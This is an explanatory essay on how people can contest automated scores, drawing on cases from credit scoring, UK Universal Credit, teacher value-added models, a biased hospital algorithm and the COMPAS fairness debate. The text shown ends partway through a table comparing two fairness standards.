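# Contesting automated scores: accountability, transparency and the limits of opaque decision systems

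## What does it take to contest a score?

Lenders, employers, courts, schools and welfare offices often use scores to help make decisions about people. A score is a number or grade that software computes from data about a person, and organisations use it to rank or sort people. The best-known example is the American credit score. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) traces it to 1956, when the firm Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised a three-digit number and promoted it to banks and finance companies as a prediction of who would default. FICO scores run from 300 to 850. Other organisations have since built scores for job candidates and released prisoners.

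An automated decision system consists of software and the people and rules around it. The term covers both software that decides a case alone and software whose output is one factor in a human decision, because the two are hard to separate. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop about government systems, describes a hypothetical loan officer whose rules allow approval only for credit scores above 580. The officer must refuse an applicant who scores 580, so the score decides the case even though a person signs the refusal.

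Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an automated decision and have it corrected. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) draws two requirements from earlier work by Marco Almada: access to the necessary information and a channel for requesting human intervention. The information a person needs depends on what went wrong, and a score can go wrong at several points.

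### From creditworthiness to a refusal

An invented credit score, far simpler than any real one, makes those points visible:

S = 500 + 10h − 2d

Here h is the applicant's years of credit history and d is her debt as a percentage of her income. The lender approves anyone who scores 480 or more. An applicant with four years of history and debt of 45 percent scores 500 + 40 − 90 = 450, so the lender refuses her.

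Several people made choices before that number reached the loan officer's screen.

| Step | In the example | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Creditworthiness | The lender's management |
| Proxy | Whether past borrowers fell 90 days behind on a loan | The firm that develops the score, sometimes with the lender |
| Data | Credit history and debt | The developer picks the inputs; banks and card issuers report them; a credit bureau compiles them |
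| Model | The weights +10 and −2 and the starting value of 500 | The developer's statisticians |
| Number | 450 | Nobody, if the software runs as intended |
| Cut-off | 480 | The lender's risk managers |
| Decision | Refusal | A loan officer, or software acting under the lender's rules |

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness. To score it, a developer has to substitute an observable quantity, called a proxy. The developer's chosen way of turning the construct into something computable is its operationalization. The concept of creditworthiness doesn't determine whether the cutoff for a late payment should be 90 days or 30, or whether a late payment during an illness should count like any other.

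Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that setting the cut-off is an ethical decision, which the decision maker cannot leave to statistics. In their account of lending, the lender cannot know whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from her data and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Every threshold produces errors, because some people above it default and some below it would have repaid. Setting the threshold therefore means choosing how many errors of each kind to accept.

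The officer who signs the refusal may have made none of these choices. If the applicant complains to him, he may be able to correct a figure, but he cannot change how the figures are weighted.

### Grounds for objection

She could first object that the lender used a wrong input. Suppose the credit bureau still lists a car loan that she has paid off, and her true debt is 28 percent. Her score is then 500 + 40 − 56 = 484, and she passes. For this objection, she needs the values on file for her and the name of whoever supplied them. The formula also helps, because she can use it to check whether correcting an error would change the decision. With four years of history, she passes at any debt up to 30 percent, so a correction from 45 to 35 percent would still leave her refused.

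Suppose the lender corrects the debt to 28 and refuses her again. This time a programmer has typed 3 where the announced formula has 2, and the software returns 500 + 40 − 84 = 456. Her data are now right, but the software has not applied the announced rule. She can object that this breaches procedural regularity, the principle that decisions follow a rule fixed in advance and applied the same way to everyone. To do so, she needs the announced rule and a record of what the software did in her case. Landau and colleagues ask that a system be able to reproduce any decision when it is challenged, which takes version control and careful record-keeping. Without such records, she cannot tell this refusal from one based on a wrong debt figure.

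An applicant can also object that the score does not measure creditworthiness, even when the inputs are right and the software follows the rule. Specialists call this a failure of construct validity. In the invented formula, a person who has never borrowed has h = 0 and passes only with debt of 10 percent or less. That limit may reflect a real risk of default, or it may only penalise people who are young or new to the country. Settling the question requires knowing which outcome the developer used as a proxy for creditworthiness and, from statistics about many borrowers, how well the score predicted that outcome for people with short histories. An applicant needs less evidence to object that the formula leaves out a fact about her, such as savings large enough to cover all her debts. Freiesleben and colleagues call this neglected overruling evidence and count it, along with incorrect data,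 among the reasons a decision maker should reverse a decision by its own standards.

Even a valid score needs a defensible cut-off. To argue that the cut-off should be 440 instead of 480, the applicant would need to know how often people who score between the two repay, what the lender loses on a default, and what it earns on a good loan. Some of this evidence may not exist, since a lender that refuses everybody below 480 collects no repayment records for them. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes over the threshold and hold decision makers to the standards they have already adopted, reasoning that most disputes end in negotiation and not in court. Those standards are a sensible place to start a negotiation, but relying on them leaves a badly chosen cut-off unchallenged.

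The last ground is that the law forbids the use, even if the score is accurate and the cut-off reasonable. An employer might screen job applicants by credit score where a statute bars it, or a lender might use a prohibited input. American rules on credit scoring exclude race, sex and religion. The applicant first needs to know that a score was used, by whom and for what purpose, and then she needs a list of its inputs.

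Not everyone would count all of these as contesting a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability narrowly, as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision about her be revoked. They distinguish this from justifying a model's use for the whole population, which they assign to experts who validate and audit the model. On their division, the wrong debt figure is for the applicant to contest, while the developer and lender must establish that the score is valid. Huang and Grote also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as "Bring your debt down to 30 percent." This advice assumes the refusal was correct, so it doesn't help an applicant whose debt was already 28 percent.

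A drawback of the narrow definition is that it leaves the person to find the error. Huang and Grote describe the burden of proof this way. Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the operator should instead have to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. The applicant's position supports their view, because she has a refusal letter, while the lender, the developer and the bureau hold almost all the information that would show which step failed. The wider sense of contestability, which covers all five grounds, also fits her situation better, since the refusal harms her equally whichever step produced it.

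### Transparency, explanation, auditability and accountability

Critics of automated decisions ask for contestability and several other things. A lender could provide any one of these without the rest, though critics often treat them as if they came together.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its code, data, rules or results. The applicant can calculate her score of 450 herself if the lender publishes its formula and cut-off, but she cannot contest the score if the lender has no office that hears complaints.

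An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, in terms the recipient can use. A letter telling a loan applicant that her debt lowered her score by 90 points explains a good deal about the refusal without disclosing the rest of the formula. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that many policy texts provide for explainability but don't specify whether the explanation should cover the whole model or the single decision, or whether it should come before or after the decision. The difference matters to the applicant because a general description of how the lender weighs debt would not reveal that it had the wrong figure for hers.

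A system is auditable if it provides enough records and access for an outsider to check how it behaved. A lender could log every decision and let an accounting firm rerun ten thousand of them while telling applicants nothing. The firm might well find a mistyped weight in the scoring formula, but an applicant whose score it affected might never hear of it.

Accountability is the duty to justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) stresses that it is a relation between particular parties, so it is always useful to ask to whom someone is accountable. He cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender may answer in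 confidence to a banking supervisor who can fine it, but owe no answer to an applicant it refuses.

A score can be contestable with little transparency. A lender with a secret formula could still let refused applicants bring payslips and bank statements to an officer who has the power to overrule the score. The applicant with the paid-off car loan would probably win that way. But neither she nor the officer would discover the mistyped weight, so a complaints channel without information about the formula works only for some grounds of challenge.

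### Why the applicant may be unable to find out

A score is opaque when the people it affects cannot learn how it was produced. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by the nature of learned models.

A lender could keep even a simple formula secret, including the invented one, which fits on one line. Citron and Pasquale report that credit bureaus routinely turned down requests for details of their scoring and protected their methods as trade secrets. Borrowers could learn that the share of their credit limit in use affected their score, but not whether using 25 percent was better or worse than using 15. A 2003 American law gave them access to their scores and four "key factors", but not the weight of any factor.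 The applicant in the invented case might read "level of debt" and "length of credit history" on such a notice without learning that she would have been approved if her debt were 15 percentage points lower.

Disclosing a formula does not help a person who cannot read it. If the lender handed over its formula as several thousand lines of program code, the applicant would have to pay someone, such as a software engineer, to find the mistyped weight. The officials who hear appeals may also need expert help. Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor, warned in 2008 that they tend to presume the computer is right. Expert testimony could correct that presumption, but Citron expected American courts to reject it as too expensive under the cost-benefit test they apply to procedural rights.

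An expert and full disclosure may not be enough to contest a score from a learned model. A computer fits such a model to past cases, and the result may combine hundreds of inputs so that the effect of debt depends on all the others. The applicant then has no fixed "−2" to point to, and the developer may be no better able than the applicant to explain a refusal in a sentence. Landau and colleagues think that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability and that governments should not use them where people have a right to contest. They also think the difficulty depends partly on design choices, since designers who plan for challenges from the start can build systems that allow them.

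Lack of money and time limits a challenge even when nothing is hidden. In *Challenging the Machine*, a short Lawfare article on the same workshop, the organisers list the imbalance of resources between citizen and government as a separate obstacle, alongside opaque letters and trade secrets.

### The start of the legal debate

American lawyers first took up these problems in relation to government. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from two sets of safeguards in administrative law. An agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and an opportunity to be heard, and an agency that makes a general rule must usually let the public comment. She argued that software both decides individual cases and makes general rules, but that agencies were providing neither set of safeguards. A programmer who turns a benefits rule into code has to interpret it, and that interpretation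 governs every case. Her example is a federal rule that limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Her main case was Colorado, which launched a new benefits system in September 2004. The system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions on medical assistance, food stamps and welfare. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, against a national rate of 5.5 percent. Citron traced many of the errors to rules that programmers had translated wrongly. The system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so people who lost benefits could not readily tell whether the state had their facts or its own rules wrong. Programmers had written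 those rules by hand, without a learned model, but the people affected knew as little about how their cases were decided as the applicant who scores 456.

Six years later Citron and Pasquale extended the argument to private scoring. They conceded that constitutional due process does not bind FICO or the credit bureaus, because they are not part of the state, but argued that its values should guide the oversight of anyone with so much power over people's lives. Since 1970 Americans have had the right to inspect their credit records and dispute errors in them, but the bureaus did not have to reveal how they turned a record into a score.

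Critics of credit scoring cited a study of 500,000 files as evidence that the scores were arbitrary. In that study, 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus. This doesn't quite show that the scores were arbitrary, because the bureaus may have held different records on the same person, in which case the fault lay in the data and not in the formulas. But nobody outside the bureaus could find out which it was, so the figure supports the critics' complaint about secrecy better than their charge of arbitrariness.

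They proposed different rights for different stages of scoring. While a firm gathers data, people should be able to inspect and correct it and learn where it came from. The calculation should be public by default, but experts should review it in private where a trade secret deserves protection. A firm should notify people when it passes on their scores, and scoring systems used in employment, insurance and health care should be licensed and audited. Much of this required new legislation, which they did not expect Congress to pass soon.

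## What is lost when a score is taken for the thing it measures?

Citron and Pasquale's proposals would let people correct the data behind a score and let experts check the calculation. A score based on accurate data and a correct calculation can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can see, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct, which is the thing to be measured, and its operationalization, which is how it is measured. In their view, computer scientists tend to miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

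### Measurement models and measurement errors

A measurement model states how a construct relates to things that somebody can observe. A measurement error model states how the recorded values differ from the true ones. Jacobs and Wallach start with height, which hardly seems to need either:

recorded height = true height + error

If a ruler's errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. This does not work for heights reported on dating websites. One study found that both men and women overstated their height there, but men did so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not remove that error, and anyone who ignored it would misjudge men's and women's heights by different amounts.

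Measuring socioeconomic status needs both kinds of model. The simplest approach assumes that status equals income and that true income equals recorded income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune and a low income, whose status is higher than her income suggests. The second caused trouble in Universal Credit, a British benefit that replaced six older ones.

The Department for Work and Pensions calculates Universal Credit automatically for each "assessment period", a month that starts on the date of the person's claim. The software adds up the wages that employers report in that period. In an example that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch, a worker receives £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29. Both payments can fall in one period, and the software then treats her as earning £2,000 a month.

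The next period may contain no wages at all, so her benefit rises again, but the two errors don't cancel because she can use only one "work allowance". The Court of Appeal set out the rule in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020). At 2020 rates, the department deducted 63 percent of a claimant's earnings above the allowance, which was £292 a month for a single parent who also received help with housing costs. With one £1,000 wage in each period, it would deduct 63 percent of £708 twice, or £892 in all. With both wages in one period, it would deduct 63 percent of £1,708, or £1,076, and nothing in the next. The worker therefore loses £184 if her full award is large enough to absorb the deduction.

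Counting pay in the month it arrives can also make a steady worker appear to earn too little. Sharon Pantellerisco, whose case the Court of Appeal described in *Pantellerisco v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), worked 16 hours a week at £8.21 an hour. That was the minimum that exempted a claimant from a cap on benefits, and the regulations converted it to about £569 a month. Her employer paid her every four weeks, so in eleven monthly periods out of twelve the software counted only four weeks' pay, £525, and the cap cost her about £490 a month.

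### A teacher's score

American school districts use "value-added" models to estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress. One of the best known is the Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, from the software company SAS, which teachers in Houston later challenged in court. Jacobs and Wallach give the equations of one of its two models. In simplified form:

student's test score = district average + sum of (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

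The sum runs over the student's current and earlier teachers. If the district average is 60, and last year's only mathematics teacher had an effect of −2 and this year's has an effect of +5, the student should score about 63. In practice, the software estimates the effects from the test scores, the average and the shares of teaching time. A teacher's effectiveness is then the district average plus the sum of her effects on her students. SAS assumes every teacher is average until the evidence raises or lowers her estimate.

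The equation assumes that a student's score depends only on current and past teachers and random error. It also assumes that teachers' effects are normally distributed around zero and add together, and that a teacher may be good at one subject and bad at another. Its most important assumption is that test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective. Some of these assumptions are reasonable simplifications. But the equation has no term for influences such as illness or private tutoring, so these end up in the error or in some teacher's effect.

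Jacobs and Wallach would first check such a score for reliability, in particular test-retest reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree as long as what is being measured has not changed. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A value-added model gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. One teacher's scores can't establish how unreliable a whole system is, but Jacobs and Wallach note that critics have found the same instability in many value-added models, including EVAAS.

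The same check would have exposed the fault in Universal Credit. The department could have run one person's wages through the software with different claim dates and seen whether her measured income changed.

### Seven questions about validity

A reliable score can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

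| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, mostly: a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No: it omits wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | Partly: broader indexes also include income |
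| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by accident? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Probably, for purchases by the very rich and very poor |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what researchers expect of the construct? | Mostly, though students from rich families have low incomes and good health |
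| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Universal Credit claimants lose money when software misreads their income |

Content validity matters most to someone contesting a score, because they can often judge it from a description of the measure alone. COMPAS, the risk assessment tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*, scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of recidivism. Its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. That definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that does not lead to an arrest.

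Suppose that 20 percent of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime within two years. The police arrest half of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would put the risk at 10 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second, even though people released in both reoffend at the same rate. More arrest data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the difference.

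Testing a score's convergent validity requires a second measure to compare it with. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher from O'Neil's book, received a low value-added score although her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents thought highly of her. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a sign that the score lacks convergent validity. But their own definition requires comparison with an already validated measure, and they offer no evidence that principals' reviews meet that standard. The conflict is a good reason to investigate her score, but it doesn't show which judgment was wrong. Agreement between measures can also mislead, since COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that count arrests and therefore share its defect.

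Consequential validity is the most disputed of the seven. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, concedes that the effects of using a measure are not obviously part of its validity. She follows the educational researcher Samuel Messick, who argued that they are, because using a measure changes the thing it measures. His argument partly holds for value-added scores. When districts tie jobs to the scores, teachers have a reason to drill students for the test, and higher test results then become weaker evidence of good teaching. Other effects seem separate from validity. A teacher's dismissal over a low score shows how much depends on the score, but not that the score was inaccurate.

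Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a difference in scores reflects the teaching or the students' circumstances. A 2020 study by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger, cited by Jacobs and Wallach, found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor students, non-white students, English learners and students in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect the students' disadvantages than that better teachers avoid those schools.

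### Medical cost and medical need

The best evidence on discriminant validity comes from health care. Some American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers usually have to guess how commercial software works, but this team had the inputs, the scores and the outcome the developer chose to predict.

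That outcome was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The software predicted it from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport, work and distrust of doctors, and to how doctors treat Black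 patients, so a score meant to measure need also measured access to care.

Jacobs and Wallach emphasize that only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because Black patients made up only about 12 percent of the sample. Comparing patients with equal scores does reveal the bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

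| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of which outcome to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 percent, while the models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick people. A simulation in the same study raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its prediction, so 26.7 percent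 is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the outcome.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It worked with the researchers to try predicting a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent by one measure.

### From hidden assumptions to a lost objection

Jacobs and Wallach write mainly for the people who build and study such systems, and they mention only in passing that teachers often could not contest decisions based on their scores. But their analysis leads to a four-step argument about contestability.

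1. Every score of a construct rests on assumptions about what to observe and how it relates to the construct.
2. When people treat the score as the construct itself, they stop seeing those assumptions.
3. Someone who objects to the score can then dispute only the inputs and the arithmetic.
4. So the most serious objection, that the score measures something else, has no place to be heard.

The cases above make the first step hard to deny. Jacobs adds that these assumptions are decisions, which somebody makes even when people haven't agreed on what the construct means. Her example is an employer that measures the quality of its staff by their average salary over the last three years. If the firm has paid women less, its decision to use salary will make them look like worse employees, even though nobody decided that they were.

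The second step is a claim about how people behave, and it is only sometimes true. It fits the documentation of COMPAS, which calls the tool an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending, although the tool's developers had chosen to count arrests. It fits the designers of Universal Credit less well, because they knew about the assumption. Documents in the *Johnson* case show that officials discussed in 2011 and 2012 whether to average people's earnings. They chose to count actual receipts because they wanted the benefit to "reflect the cash flow into the household". Claimants, however, did not know about the assumption. Danielle Johnson, one of the four single mothers who sued, testified that nobody at the job centre had told her that the date of her claim could affect her payments.

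The strongest support for the third step comes from Universal Credit. In *Automated Hardship*, Human Rights Watch (2020) describes "Janet R.", a single mother in London whose January and February wages both fell in her first assessment period. Her first payment was £388, more than £1,000 short of what she needed. When she phoned the department, an agent told her the calculation was correct. By the department's rules he was right, because her employer had reported both wages accurately and the software had added them up.

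The mothers in *Johnson* ran into the same difficulty in court. They tried to rely on a regulation that let the department set aside an employer's report that was wrong or late. The Court of Appeal held that the regulation could not help them because the reports contained no inaccuracies to correct.

The women still won, so the fourth step is too strong as stated. The court examined the measure itself and held that it was irrational for the government not to adjust for wages that arrived early because of a weekend or bank holiday. The government's lawyer had accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary. The women could get their objection heard, but they had to bring a judicial review that took more than two years and meet a threshold that the court called very high. One of the three judges stressed that the outcome depended on the particular circumstances of the case.

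Few people dispute the result. The court thought the problem might affect as many as 85,000 claimants. Three days after the judgment, a minister told the House of Commons that the department knew of around 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, according to Parallel Parliament's page *Universal Credit: Court of Appeal Judgment* (2020). Both numbers are rough, and the department may not have connected some complaints to this problem. Still, we would expect such a gap if most claimants assumed that a correct calculation meant a correct result.

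*Johnson* also shows that a law can settle the matter by definition. The regulations based earned income on the amounts received in the period. By that definition, the figure of £2,000 was exact, and it was wrong only as a measure of monthly pay. When a legislature writes a measure into the rule, an official who hears an appeal has no power to consider whether it suits what it is meant to measure, even if he clearly sees the problem. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that confusing a score with what it is meant to measure makes the objection harder to think of. Whether anyone may then hear the objection depends on the rules of the appeal.

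### Does a score only predict?

A developer might answer that its score only predicts a stated outcome, such as an arrest within two years or next year's medical bills, and that anyone can check whether the prediction comes true. On this view, the score does not measure any hidden quality, so it cannot misrepresent one.

The hospital software is a good test of this defence. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, as the defence requires, yet it still passed over sicker Black patients. The hospital wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and it used cost to identify them. Anyone who uses a prediction to decide who needs care or who is dangerous relies on a construct, even if the prediction alone needs none. This is also why Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from the usual test of a model on new data. The usual test shows whether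 the model predicts its chosen outcome in cases it has not seen. Predictive validity depends on whether the score also predicts other things that ought to go with the construct, such as the patient's actual health.

The defence works better where the predicted outcome is what the decision maker cares about. A lender that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan can reasonably predict repayment. The applicant may still object that the prediction is inaccurate or that the cut-off is too high, but she gains little by arguing about what creditworthiness means. The lender loses this defence if it sells the same score to an employer as a sign of good character.

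### Can anyone rule on a matter of degree?

Jacobs and Wallach argue that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and that people have to establish it by reasoning from several kinds of evidence. A sceptic could conclude that no appeals officer or judge can apply such a standard, because every score is valid to some extent and a reviewer who rejects one would only be replacing the developer's judgment with her own.

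Courts often rule on matters of degree, as they did in applying the irrationality test in *Johnson*. The judges acknowledged that a benefits system needs simple rules, and that such rules will be hard on some people. They found against the government because the problem was common and predictable, did serious harm, conflicted with the benefit's declared purpose, and could be fixed without upsetting the rest of the system. They did not have to say how valid a measure must be to reach that decision.

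A reviewer can also compare one measure with another, which is easier than grading a measure by itself. In the hospital experiment, for example, predicting illness instead of cost made the cost estimates somewhat less accurate but found more of the sick patients. The reviewer can ask how the developer tested its assumptions. If the developer never checked whether a teacher's score was stable from one year to the next, she can refuse to rely on the score without deciding how much instability is too much.

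The objection still has some force. When experts disagree about a score of middling quality, a reviewer will probably defer to whoever built it, and a reviewer who can reject a score only for irrationality will catch only the worst failures. Also, a teacher who proves that value-added scores are unreliable in general has not proved that she teaches well, only that the district cannot use her score as a reason to dismiss her. If the score was the district's only reason, that proof should be enough to defeat the dismissal.

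### When a language model gives the score

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that act as judges, grading work that people would otherwise assess. It links reliability to random error, where the same procedure gives inconsistent results, and validity to systematic error.

Suppose a school uses a language model to grade essays for clarity of argument. A student can test the model's reliability by submitting the same essay twice. But if the model always favours long essays, the two grades will still match, so her test won't reveal the bias. To find it, somebody has to collect essays of different lengths that teachers consider equally clear and check whether the longer ones get higher grades.

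Neither test requires anyone to look inside the model. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to measure things in research, argues more generally that researchers can validate an opaque model by comparing its outputs with criteria they have specified. The paper does not assume that the human graders are right when they and the model disagree. A disagreement may mean that the construct is ambiguous, the procedure is underspecified, or the criterion needs clarifying.

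This is encouraging for people who want to contest a learned model's output, because the most serious objection does not require reading the model's code. It does require many graded cases, which the school has and the student does not, and it depends on who chooses the criteria. *The Measurement Revolution* also points out that a neural network often captures more than any given criterion does, and that the surplus may reflect a better construct or irrelevant features. If a school cannot tell which, it has no good answer for a student whose essay matched a classmate's on every stated criterion but got a lower grade.

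## Which parts of a decision does the model leave out?

A score can measure the right thing and still lead to an unfair decision, because people decide what to do with it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers who try to build fair software tend to leave those people out. The paper traces this habit to abstraction, a basic concept in computer science, which means describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. This lets a programmer use the same method to predict loan defaults, bad hires and new crimes.

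Selbst and colleagues distinguish three "frames", or places to draw the boundary around a system. The algorithmic frame contains only the model. Its designer takes the data and outcomes as given and asks how accurately the model connects them. The data frame adds the data and outcomes, so a designer can ask whether they are biased and compare results between groups. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the model. For a tool that scores defendants before trial, this frame includes the judge, and the output is release, bail or detention rather than a score.

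"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" argues that fairness is a property of a court's decision, so calling the software it uses fair by itself is a category error. The paper describes five ways of making this error, which it calls traps.

| Trap | The mistake | An example from the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Designers model only part of the system that has to be fair | They test the score and ignore what judges do with it |
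| Portability | They reuse a tool made for one social setting in another | A method for predicting good hires becomes a method for predicting missed court dates |
| Formalism | They treat a formula as the full meaning of a social concept | They call a tool fair because its error rates match |
| Ripple effect | They overlook how a tool changes the behaviour and values of those around it | Defendants give dishonest answers to a risk questionnaire |
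| Solutionism | They never ask whether the problem needs technology | A county buys a tool when it could release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default |

The framing and formalism traps matter most to a person who wants to challenge a decision.

### A guarantee that stops short of the judge

The developer of a risk assessment tool might promise that a county using its thresholds for low, medium and high risk will not treat racial groups differently by more than some percentage. Selbst and colleagues point out that the promise holds only if judges follow the tool's recommendations.

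Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. Judges follow it in 70 percent of cases, the rate that *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports from one trial. In the remaining cases they decide as they did before they had the tool, when they detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants. If the cases they decide themselves are typical, they now detain 33 percent of Black defendants (21 + 12) and 27 percent of white defendants (21 + 6), a gap of six percentage points that is absent from the tool's recommendations.

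Selective departures from the tool's recommendations can do more damage. If judges release a third of the white defendants whom the tool would detain but otherwise follow its recommendations, the figures become 30 and 20 percent. More thorough testing of the tool would not reveal either problem.

A human decision maker can reverse the effect of a fairness measure. Designers often remove race or sex from a model's inputs to reduce disparities. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that this can increase disparities when the person reading the prediction already holds a biased belief, because the prediction no longer contains information that would correct that belief. The paper also reports an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a mathematics test, with the average score of similar test-takers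 as a guide. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined rated women lower, although women had done better. When the averages were separate for each sex, the gap disappeared. Estimating test scores is very different from setting bail, and the researchers call the results preliminary, but the experiment shows why a property of the software need not carry over to the decision.

### Why a formula cannot settle what is fair

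The formalism trap is about how fairness is defined. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that reducing it to a formula loses all three features.

Fairness is procedural because the reasons for a decision matter as well as the result. An American employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for poor work generally does not, though she loses her job either way. Fairness is contextual because the same mistake does more harm in some settings than in others. An employer who wrongly shortlists a candidate wastes an interview, but a court that wrongly rates a defendant dangerous may keep him in jail. Fairness is contestable because people keep arguing about what it requires, and change the answer through legislation, lawsuits and campaigns. Selbst and colleagues think that to write one definition into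 code is "to pick sides", and that doing so without a transparent process violates democratic ideals.

One disputed example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and counts any score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low risk.

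Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures support this fairly well, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with that rating were arrested again.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the two standards. ProPublica tested for error-rate balance, which requires that the false positive rate and the false negative rate each be equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flags as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it fails to flag. Northpointe defended predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged people in each group go on to have a new arrest.

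An invented example shows why the standards conflict. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 60 percent of the people in each group who will have one. The last two columns show two versions of the tool for Group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New arrest | 50 | 20 | 20 |
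| Flagged, new arrest | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
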